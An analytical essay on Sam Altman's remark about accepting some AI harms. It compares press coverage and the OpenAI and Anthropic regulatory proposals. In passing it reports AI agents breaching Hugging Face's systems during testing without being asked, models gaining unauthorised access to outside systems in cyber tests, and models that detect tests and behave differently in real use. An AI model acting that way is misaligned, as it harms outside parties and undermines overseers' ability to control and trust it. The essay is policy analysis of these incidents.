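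Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, opens by contrasting Altman with Amodei and prints the longest version of the remark about a single laboratory. Like Ginzburg, he reports that Altman supports tough regulation in some areas. In Wheatley's paraphrase, Altman wants rules to target catastrophic risks and otherwise leave people free to experiment, and he warns that excessive restrictions could keep people from the most beneficial tools. This is the fullest description of the policy behind the slogan, although most of it is in Wheatley's words.

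The news agencies and business press used milder language than Altman did. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026) and Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026), for Fox Business, both replace "bad things happening" with "risks" in their headlines. Altman conceded more than these headlines suggest, because he said that some bad things "are going to happen", whereas a risk may never materialise.

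Other headlines were harsher. Tangermann's recasts Altman's acceptance of some bad things as suffering "for the glories of AI". Forster's headline in the Daily Beast calls the remark a terrifying proclamation without describing it. The article itself is much better. It quotes Altman on hacks, scams and misuse and reports that he would not accept a serious loss of control, but it does not mention that he had endorsed a slowdown.

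The Swedish site Omni published one of the earliest reports, late on 4 October. In *Altman*, Malmén (2026) shortened the remark about a single laboratory and changed its meaning. In the Swedish version, Altman disagrees that the technology is so powerful and dangerous that one laboratory in San Francisco should have it, which could mean that he doubts the danger. In the longer English version, he says he understands people who hold that view but objects to their solution.

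### When did he endorse the slowdown?

Several reports put Altman's support for a slowdown beside his remarks to Politico, and some give no date, so a reader could conclude that he expressed both on the same occasion.

| Report | How it describes Altman's view of a slowdown | When it places this |
|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | He backed Amodei's call | The day of Amodei's essay |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | He and other executives agreed with Amodei | After Amodei's call "last month" |
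| Sunil, The American Bazaar | He backed Amodei's call, which narrowed the gap between the companies | Recently, before the interview |
| Mészáros, 444.hu | He agreed with Amodei's call | No date |
| Ginzburg, Ynet | He expressed support for slowing the most advanced models | No date |
| Wheatley, SiliconANGLE | He "said he agrees" with Amodei's call | No date for the agreement |
| Revell, Fox Business | He was "pushing back" against Anthropic's call for slower development | No date |

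Only Stanciuc gives an exact day, and it matches the date of Altman's post, 12 September. The undated reports do not contradict this. Mészáros mentions the agreement in passing, in the past tense. Ginzburg calls it interesting that Altman comes close to his rival's position on this point but does not say when he did.

Wheatley comes closest to reporting a second endorsement. He mentions the agreement in the middle of his summary of the interview, so anyone who read only that paragraph would think Altman had just repeated it. But he does not quote Altman on the subject, and he links to his own 13 September story about the original posts. Altman may well have brought up pacing with Bordelon. Malmén's label for his link to the Politico article describes Altman as having moved some way towards Anthropic's more cautious position, so the article evidently discussed the two companies' convergence.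 Still, none of these reports quotes Altman repeating the endorsement to Politico, so the interview should not count as a renewal of the one he made on 12 September.

There is also no good evidence that Altman retracted what he wrote in September. Revell's summary suggests he did, because it says he pushed back against a call for slower development. But the remarks other outlets quote are about how strictly to regulate AI and who should have access to it, and he could hold those views at any speed of development. The summary most likely conflated two things Anthropic had asked for, stricter rules and a slower pace, and applied Altman's disagreement about the rules to both.

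### What was the "unacceptable trade-off"?

Stanciuc, Wheatley and Mészáros report that Altman called it "completely unacceptable" for a single laboratory to hold the technology and share out its benefits. Ginzburg reports a similar phrase, "an unacceptable deal", but writes that he used it to describe the demand that progress stop until every cyberattack, fraud or misuse can be prevented.

The two versions imply different positions. If Altman was rejecting control by one laboratory, he was talking about who should have AI, and companies could slow down together without any of them gaining a monopoly. If he was rejecting a halt until AI is safe from all misuse, he was talking about the pace of development, which would bring him much closer to disputing the case for pacing. Even then he would not have been contradicting Amodei, who had ruled out a halt and had never asked for a guarantee against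 all misuse.

The first version has better support. Wheatley quotes the whole description of the single laboratory, followed immediately by Altman's verdict. Mészáros, working in another language, connects the same two remarks. Ginzburg quotes only the phrase and attaches it to a demand stated in her own words.

Ginzburg's version probably combines two remarks. Altman said that he "wouldn't take a trade" that promised no hacks or scams, and he called control by a single laboratory an unacceptable "trade-off". Hebrew can use the same word, *iska*, for both "trade" and "trade-off". Kikar HaShabbat uses it for the trade he would not take, and Ginzburg uses it for the deal he found unacceptable. Someone summarising the interview in Hebrew could easily have moved "unacceptable" from the second remark to the first.

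That would not explain why Ginzburg mentions a halt. In the English quotations, Altman never says that perfect safety would require stopping development. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes him to mean that it would require severe restrictions on access, which fits the remark about a single laboratory. Wheatley does write that Altman opposes "slamming the brakes" on development entirely, so Ginzburg may have had some basis in the interview for mentioning a halt. But Wheatley is also paraphrasing, and opposing a complete stop is consistent with what Altman said in September, that pacing did not mean stopping.

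The two remarks are related, which may be another reason they became mixed up. The imaginary laboratory in San Francisco keeps the technology to itself to "make sure nothing bad happens". Altman objects that the public would lose access to AI in exchange for this safety.

### Did he dismiss the danger of losing control?

Ginzburg's article begins by reporting that Altman has come out against people who warn of "horror scenarios" in which humans lose control of AI, and the summary above it also describes him as rejecting such scenarios. Forster, Stanciuc, Sunil and TechSpot instead report that he would not accept a serious loss of control. The difference matters because someone who thinks such a loss is possible and intolerable has a much stronger reason to slow down than someone who thinks it is far-fetched.

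The verb "accept" may have caused the confusion, because accepting a risk can mean tolerating it or admitting that it exists. In a literal translation of the last sentence of Mészáros's report, Altman is unwilling to accept that AI involves "catastrophic risks" or that people could lose control of it. On its own, that could be read as denying that these risks exist. In the English, Altman is clearly talking about which risks to run, because he tells people to accept bounded risks "in exchange for the benefits" and not to accept catastrophic ones.

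His other statements support this reading. In his September posts, he called losing control to AI unacceptable. Sunil also quotes him, apparently from his earlier interview with Fortune, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and that he gets nervous when he hears that some people think they have solved it well enough to continue training. Ginzburg later writes that Altman does not want anyone to ignore the dangers. Her opening therefore seems to be a mistaken summary of his argument with strict safety advocates about hacks and scams.

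Malmén and Kikar HaShabbat both leave out Altman's exception for catastrophic risks. Malmén may have done so simply because his article is only a few sentences long. The omission is more misleading in Kikar HaShabbat's article, which goes from Altman's remarks to Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, who puts the chance that everyone will die from the development of superhuman AI at about 50%. A reader could easily conclude that this was one of the bad things Altman wanted the world to accept.

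## Where do OpenAI and Anthropic differ on regulation?

In the Politico interview, Altman objected to people who think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and distribute the benefits. Stanciuc reports that an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. That is accurate and might reassure a start-up worried about paperwork, but it doesn't address Altman's concern about who gets to use the most powerful models, since the rules would cover those models.

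Anthropic could have given a better answer by pointing out that it does not propose the arrangement Altman rejects. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for American lawmakers, alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Nothing in the framework reserves AI for one company. Its suggested safeguards include a rule that the regulator must hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them. In the essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and warns that powerful AI could allow a sudden seizure of power.

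Anthropic's proposed rules could let a company keep a model for itself. If a government blocks a model's release but not its use inside the company, staff can keep working with a system that the public cannot have, and can use it to build the next one. Anthropic wants companies to report on the risks of internal use, but it is unclear whether the bans it suggests would cover that use. The same problem arises when a company withholds a model voluntarily, which Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI must be willing to do.

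Amodei also writes that the most powerful systems may one day look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. Governments let very few organisations hold such materials, so similar rules could limit AI to a few organisations, though the state would choose them. Amodei wants lawmakers to deal with today's dangers first.

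Altman may have been thinking of Anthropic's conduct more than its policy papers. In the spring, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of business customers, reportedly including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman accused it of fear-based marketing and said some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he warned again in August that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI.

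OpenAI has its own plans for selective access. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the most capable models should reach governments, operators of critical infrastructure, allies and "trusted partners". He also quotes Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Such a forum would be more accountable than a private laboratory, but its members would still decide who gets the technology.

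Critics of Anthropic usually argue that strict rules protect the companies that can afford to follow them, a less extreme charge than Altman's. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market, and argues that Amodei's plan would restrict open-source AI. Answering similar criticism in August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reports. The framework supports his claim with respect to start-ups, which fall far below its thresholds. A large company that releases open models has more reason to worry. It would find it harder to satisfy an evaluator, because an open model can't be recalled once people have copied it and users can remove its safeguards.

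### The two federal proposals

OpenAI published its counterpart to Anthropic's framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. The blueprint outlines a federal law that would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
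|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers, with no numerical threshold | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and which earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, self-improving AI | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research that adds to these risks |
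| Testing | CAISI evaluates the most capable models before public release | Developers test their own models, and an independent evaluator gives a second opinion |
| Other outside checks | Yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments | Evaluators publish reviews of the company's risk reports |
| Power to block a release | None | Yes, with several options for how to limit it |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue |
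| State laws on the same risks | Federal law should override them | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly |

The most important difference is whether the government could block a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed OpenAI's blueprint, describes Anthropic's proposal as "a sharply different answer" on this point. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test a model and recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to release it. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. The testing requirement would take effect only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity to do the testing.

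OpenAI's reason is that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to keep releasing models in small steps. Its position has some merit, because a young agency will make mistakes, and an administration could use a veto to reward or punish particular companies. But a company that didn't mind bad publicity could release a model CAISI considered catastrophic, provided it published CAISI's findings and its own response.

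Anthropic's version of the power is milder than Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, suggests. An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it carries passengers, but in the approach Anthropic sets out in most detail, a company would not need permission to release a model. The agency would step in when it found a violation, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough time or access, or an assessment showing a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

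Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could narrow this further by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. It says they could "begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. Altman also used "lighter-touch" to describe the regulation OpenAI favours. OpenAI's plan is arguably stricter on timing, since a government body would test the most capable models before the public could use them. Amodei's essay is firmer than the framework. He writes that frontier models should have to go through testing, and that a release should be blocked or reversed if the model falls short.

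The plans also differ in what the public would learn. Anthropic wants evaluators to say publicly whether they disagree with a company's main claims about risk and whether the company has redacted too much of its report. The company generally could not restrict what evaluators publish, except for confidential information. Under OpenAI's plan, technical assessors would report to CAISI, which would use their findings to advise policymakers. The company itself would disclose CAISI's findings on released models to the public.

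Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about penalties. It would tie fines to revenue, though it doesn't name a figure. This matters because fixed fines mean little to companies of this size. At the annual revenues ThePrint gave in August, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes and OpenAI every thirteen. OpenAI leaves the penalties to lawmakers. Both companies oppose blanket legal immunity for companies that comply.

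The disagreement over state law would matter most if Congress passed a weak law. OpenAI wants one national framework to replace state laws on frontier safety, leaving states free to legislate on matters such as child protection and electricity. It makes this conditional on a "comprehensive" federal law, but the law it proposes includes no power to block a release. Anthropic would let Congress displace state law only with a regime that matches or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and would have courts resolve doubts in the states' favour. If Congress adopted OpenAI's blueprint as written, states would probably lose the chance to create a power to stop dangerous releases, which Anthropic would want them to keep.

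Neither company proposed a limit on the speed of AI development in June. OpenAI came closer to the subject, writing that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" and asking CAISI to measure progress towards self-improving AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, even if that meant giving up capability, but did not say who would enforce them. The compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is a more definite rule than anything in OpenAI's two documents.

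### Three state laws

While Congress debated, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

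New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires companies to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

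Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass all three. An analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that the company backed SB 53 while legislators were still considering it. According to the same analysis, legislators weakened the bill. Among other changes, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for companies to publicly disclose the risks of models they use internally.

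OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and asked readers to imagine winning the Space Race under such rules. The title of Lehane's (2025) accompanying letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, shows that the company wanted California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with its own law.

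By June 2026, OpenAI was calling SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 the foundation for federal legislation. Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws first and Congress then adopts them nationally. In September he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" all three laws. That fairly describes its position in 2026 but omits that the company had fought SB 53 a year earlier.

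In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

### Has OpenAI become stricter?

Ginzburg reports that Altman partly attributed OpenAI's support for stricter regulation to recent AI incidents. The company's position has changed since 2025, when it resisted a California law that mainly requires disclosure. By September 2026, it wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning.

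The Hugging Face breach explains at most part of the change in OpenAI's position. OpenAI published its blueprint seven weeks before news of the breach, so the breach cannot explain why it came to support SB 53 or asked for compulsory testing. The breach probably explains what OpenAI added in August. In the blueprint, OpenAI wanted companies to report safety incidents "involving deployed models". The breach happened during testing and mainly involved an internal research model, so that rule, read literally, would not have required a report.

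Anthropic's framework might not have required a company to report the breach either. Its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The breach hurt nobody and did limited damage, so a company's lawyers could have argued that it fell outside all of these.

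On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close the gap by having SB 53 require companies to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported the request and called it "a surprising 180". OpenAI had already reversed its position by June, but the substance of this request was new. In September, Lehane repeated a further demand, that companies promptly notify in writing any organisation whose protected systems their models break into.

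Over the same period, he came to accept a larger role for the states. On 15 July he warned them against "policy creep" and "mission creep", and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Eight weeks later he endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. He still preferred that the federal government do this, but thought California could start. He wrote that OpenAI had previously not backed some of the four bills, but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

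Another explanation is commercial. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that compulsory monitoring would raise costs for smaller developers and could become a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not. The revenue threshold in SB 53 weakens the objection for now because it spares small companies, but lawmakers could lower the threshold. Kimura thought the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

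OpenAI still has not endorsed giving the government power to block a model's release. Lehane wrote in September that the company expected to support bills that "materially" raise the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently. A bill that included this power could qualify, but he did not mention one.

### The White House Accord

Amodei and Brockman signed the White House Accord for Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 September, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. The two-page document calls AI "super intelligence", which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

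*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of control over their frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not unintentionally hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

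The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a process for putting the technical controls in place by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

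These deadlines are for setting up the auditing system. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every date before an auditor had examined a single model.

The accord's content is closer to OpenAI's blueprint than to Anthropic's framework, because an auditor checks the company's controls but nobody outside the company can block anything. Amodei signed it but wants binding law as well. OpenAI's signature does not show that it prefers voluntary rules, since Lehane had written three weeks earlier that the risks demanded "more than voluntary commitments".

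### Agreement, disagreement and rhetoric

The two companies agree on much of what regulation should do. Both want a federal law that binds a small number of large developers and leaves start-ups alone. They would require published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside review, whistleblower protection and strong security around model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Both also treat AI that speeds up AI research as a danger that governments should track. They disagreed much more a year earlier, when OpenAI was resisting SB 53.

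The main remaining disagreement is over who makes the final decision. OpenAI would leave it to the developer after a government test, while Anthropic would give the government the means to overrule the developer, within some set of legal limits. Their disagreement over state law makes this one more consequential, because OpenAI's approach could also stop a state from creating that power itself. Their differences over penalties and over what evaluators may publish are smaller, and a congressional committee could probably settle them quickly.

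Anthropic does not propose to regulate most of the hacks and scams that Altman was prepared to tolerate, though. Its proposed obligations for developers concern four categories of catastrophic risk, which do not include scams. Most hacking would not qualify either, because the framework counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to significant death, injury or damage. OpenAI has endorsed tighter rules than the framework contains on at least one everyday harm. SB 1119, one of the four bills Lehane backed in September, would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.

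## Can someone favour a slowdown and still accept some harm?

Altman's two positions seem to conflict. In September he agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI. In October he told people to accept some bad things because AI will do far more good than harm. If the benefits are that large, every month of delay withholds a lot of good, so his reason for tolerating harm also seems to be a reason to go faster.

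Altman's September posts were about how quickly new AI capabilities arrive, while his October remark was mainly about who may use existing ones and how many scams and hacks society will tolerate as a result. This difference resolves most of the conflict between them. He can consistently hold that the next model should wait until OpenAI knows how to control it, and that the public should then be able to use it even though some people will use it to cheat others.

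Altman's argument from benefits also applies differently to limited harms and to catastrophes. After a wave of scams, the victims have lost money, banks change their procedures, and everyone else goes on using AI. A catastrophe could end the benefits along with much else. Someone who expects decades of good from AI should therefore be willing to give up a year or two of it to protect the rest. Amodei reasons similarly, since he counts the deaths that a delay would cause and still calls for a slowdown.

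The two positions may even support each other. Altman accepts harm while society "figures out the resilience", which takes time because banks, police forces and software maintainers have to learn what a new model can do before they can defend against it. If a much better hacking tool arrives before they have dealt with the last one, they may never catch up, and the harm he describes as temporary could become permanent.

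### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI advances in ten steps, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if safeguards lag behind, or 0.1% if they have caught up. With lagging safeguards, the chance of getting through all ten steps safely is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95.1%, so the total risk is about 4.9%. If safeguards have caught up at every step, the total risk is about 1.0%. A slowdown that gave safety work enough time would therefore remove roughly four-fifths of the risk.

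Suppose also that wide public access to AI leads to 100,000 serious scams a year, and that limiting access to a tenth as many people would cut this to 10,000. But the other nine-tenths would lose the benefits of AI.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe over ten steps | Serious scams per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development, wide access | 4.9% | 100,000 |
| Fast development, narrow access | 4.9% | 10,000 |
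| Slower development, wide access | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| Slower development, narrow access | 1.0% | 10,000 |

In his statements, Altman favours slower development with wide access. The people he criticised want narrow access, with AI left to a single laboratory. In the example, pace affects only the risk of catastrophe and access affects only the scams, so he could disagree with them completely about access and still agree with Amodei about pace.

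The example favours a slowdown by assuming that companies use the extra time well. It also leaves out that ten slower steps take more years, which means more scams before the last step but also more years for people to use the earlier models.

All four policies in the table carry some risk, so Altman's statement that people should not accept "the really catastrophic risk" would rule out all of them if taken literally. He presumably means that the risk must be very low. Anyone who wants to slow AI down without abandoning it, including Amodei, accepts some chance of catastrophe as well as some ordinary harm. Altman told Fortune in September that a 10% risk was unacceptable, but people who agree with that could still disagree widely about what would be low enough.

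### What Altman had said before

Altman's October complaint about restricting access in the name of safety was nearly the same as an argument he had been making since at least August, when he appeared on David Senra's podcast. According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, he said many people were "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they felt they had to protect the world and would trade "a lot of liberty for safety". He wanted society and AI models to evolve together.

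TechRadar took Altman to be expanding on a view that governments should not regulate AI. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June proposal for compulsory federal testing. The quoted remarks are about how much liberty to give up, and someone can object to giving up a lot while supporting a good deal of regulation.

In early September, Altman gave Axios examples of the good he had in mind. One person had used an earlier model to build software and sold it to 50 people at around $500 a month. Someone else had made a computer game that he thought only OpenAI's staff would find funny. Software with so few customers could rarely pay for a team of engineers, and Altman argued that cheap AI makes it worth building. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* calls this a hypothesis with anecdotes attached. The examples help explain what he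 means by agency, because a single laboratory handing out benefits would be unlikely to think of making that game. But they are very weak evidence for his forecast that the good will exceed the bad by orders of magnitude.

Four days before that interview came out, Altman had told the same Axios reporter that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web attributed the two messages to OpenAI's need to convince two audiences, not to hypocrisy. It argued that proof of benefits answers public hostility to AI, and that a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against. This may well explain why Altman makes both points so often, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

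Altman's remarks at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, came closest to what he later told Politico. The Russian technology site iXBT.com covered them on 17 September in *«Мир имеет полное право бояться ИИ»* ("The world has every right to fear AI"). Altman said that some incidents are unavoidable with any new technology, and that he cared most about a good culture of reporting them and learning from them. He gave aviation as his model, because American authorities investigate every incident thoroughly. He also said it was understandable that people fear losing control of AI or a few laboratories gaining too much power.

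Altman made the October remark within days of endorsing Amodei's call, so it is poor evidence that he had retreated from that call. He seems to have held both views all along and seen no conflict between them.

But the word "incidents" covers more than misuse. In October Altman defended tolerating what people do with AI, whereas his September remarks followed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had acted without being asked. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic had also found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Narrower public access would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened while the companies were testing their models. Such incidents depend on how carefully and quickly companies develop AI, which pacing is meant to change.

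Someone who wants a slowdown can still call such incidents unavoidable if they treat them as warnings and slow down when they occur. The aviation comparison supports this only in part. American accident investigators are independent of the airlines and manufacturers. Amodei uses the comparison to emphasise approval beforehand, while Altman uses it to emphasise learning afterwards. Learning afterwards works in aviation partly because even the worst crash leaves other people alive to investigate it.

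### Where pace and access overlap

Hacking is the clearest exception to the worked example's assumption that scams and catastrophes are separate problems with separate causes. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a thief empty bank accounts or a saboteur shut down a power grid. Altman included "major hacks" among the harms he would not give up AI's benefits to eliminate, yet OpenAI, in its own blueprint for federal law, treats cyberattacks as one of the main dangers from frontier models.

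Separating acceptable from unacceptable harm by the amount of damage works well after an attack, but a developer has to decide who gets a model before anyone knows what its users will attempt. Suppose, in the invented example, that wide access adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk at each step, because one user among millions might manage something catastrophic. Wide access then raises the total risk from 4.9% to about 6.8% with fast development, and from 1.0% to about 3.0% with slower development. The slowdown still removes more than half of the risk, but wide access triples what remains. Altman could then no longer defend wide access by arguing that the world can live with scams, because wide access would also add to the risk of catastrophe.

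OpenAI's plans for selective access suggest it recognises this. In practice, Altman's position is probably closer to wide access for most models and narrow access for the most dangerous ones. That position is easier to defend than the slogan, and closer to what Anthropic did with Mythos, which he criticised.

Access is also difficult to take back. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though businesses that rely on it would suffer. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which TechRadar notes it released as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, slowing the next one does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Altman's advice to accept only "risks that we understand" would deal with this if companies reliably understood their models before releasing them.

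It also matters who decides which harms are tolerable. OpenAI makes money when more people use its models, so it has a financial reason to classify a harm as acceptable. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the company, wrote about a clip in which Altman was asked why the world should trust OpenAI. Marcus preferred Altman's answer of "You shouldn't" to a similar question from a Bloomberg reporter three years earlier.

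That older answer is a fair argument for outside checks. The evaluators and government tests that Altman and OpenAI have since endorsed would make it harder for the company to hide or understate a harm. But OpenAI would still decide what to release, so these checks would only partly remove the conflict of interest.

The people who suffer the harm may also get little of the benefit. Altman justifies accepting bad things partly by appealing to people's agency, but someone who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam may never have used AI. Likewise, Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Altman adds up the good and the bad across a whole society, and that total can be large and positive even when particular people lose badly.

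Societies accept this sort of bargain in other areas. Cars kill pedestrians who don't drive, and few people want to ban cars. But legislators set the rules, drivers need licences and insurance, and victims can sue. For AI, liability would be one way to make the companies that profit from wide access pay for some of the harm it causes. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability when people used its models to cause serious harm, as long as it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. That is hard to reconcile with the company's June blueprint, which opposed blanket immunity for developers that comply with the law. It is much more reasonable for a company to ask the public to accept some harm if it expects to compensate the victims.

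### The critics and the replies to them

Tangermann, writing for Futurism, accused Altman of being willing to "throw humanity under the bus" for a society powered by AI. He also claimed that Altman wants the industry excused, but that fits poorly with OpenAI's request in August that California require more monitoring. His criticism of the remark's timing is stronger, because Altman asked for tolerance after a summer in which his company's own systems had done the damage.

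Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to who was making the decision. Kikar HaShabbat reports that he promised not to let a handful of technology oligarchs make such choices for the public. Altman could answer that he agrees, since he had just called it unacceptable for one laboratory to control AI, and OpenAI had been asking Congress for binding safety rules. However, DeSantis was talking about who sets the acceptable level of harm, and giving many people access to AI does not give them a say in its safety standards.

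On 28 September, a week before the governor's criticism appeared in the Israeli report, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report his argument that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. The request was more conditional than their headline suggests. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida wanted to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Altman could support something like the limit on development, which resembles Amodei's idea of pacing with outside confirmation, and still oppose the limit on minors' access. He would presumably prefer a federal law, though, to an order against his company alone.

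Kikar HaShabbat also reports that Marcus accused Altman of saying the quiet part out loud in the interview. In Marcus's view, the public is being asked to put up with the harm so that people like Altman can become rich and powerful. The best reply is that a self-interested argument can still be correct, and that users of AI also benefit, including the man with 50 customers. Altman has so far mostly expressed confidence, and the reply would be stronger if he had offered evidence of how the gains compare with the losses.

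Aronoff (2026) argued in the New Republic article *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* that the remark was bad but Altman's dominance of the conversation was worse. She has a point, since the head of a company that sells AI is an odd choice of authority on how much harm from AI is reasonable. But he runs one of the few companies that can slow frontier development, and the public needs to know what he thinks to hold him to it. Her complaint would also apply to Amodei, whose essay set the terms of the debate.

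Two former OpenAI employees raised a harder objection, though neither seems to have been responding to the interview. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in The Atlantic the day before Politico published its interview. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing models and improving their safeguards when something goes wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he concluded that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable.

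If Robinson is right, a company that gets used to small, tolerable failures will keep the same habits when its failures become catastrophic. He wants AI companies to use several layers of safeguards, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI, has similar regrets. Kikar HaShabbat reports that he is sorry he supported releasing the technology in stages, because he thinks this leads to dangers on the scale of extinction.

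There is still a good case for trial and error. Robinson himself warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use. If so, companies can learn from real use what no laboratory test would show, and releasing models in small steps lets them learn while mistakes still do little harm. This defence depends on the steps staying small, and so on the pace of development. It also does little to excuse the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

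OpenAI's reply to Robinson also relied on pace. The company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Altman's tolerance of harm is reasonable only if that is true, because people who accept small failures from today's models have not agreed to larger ones from the next.

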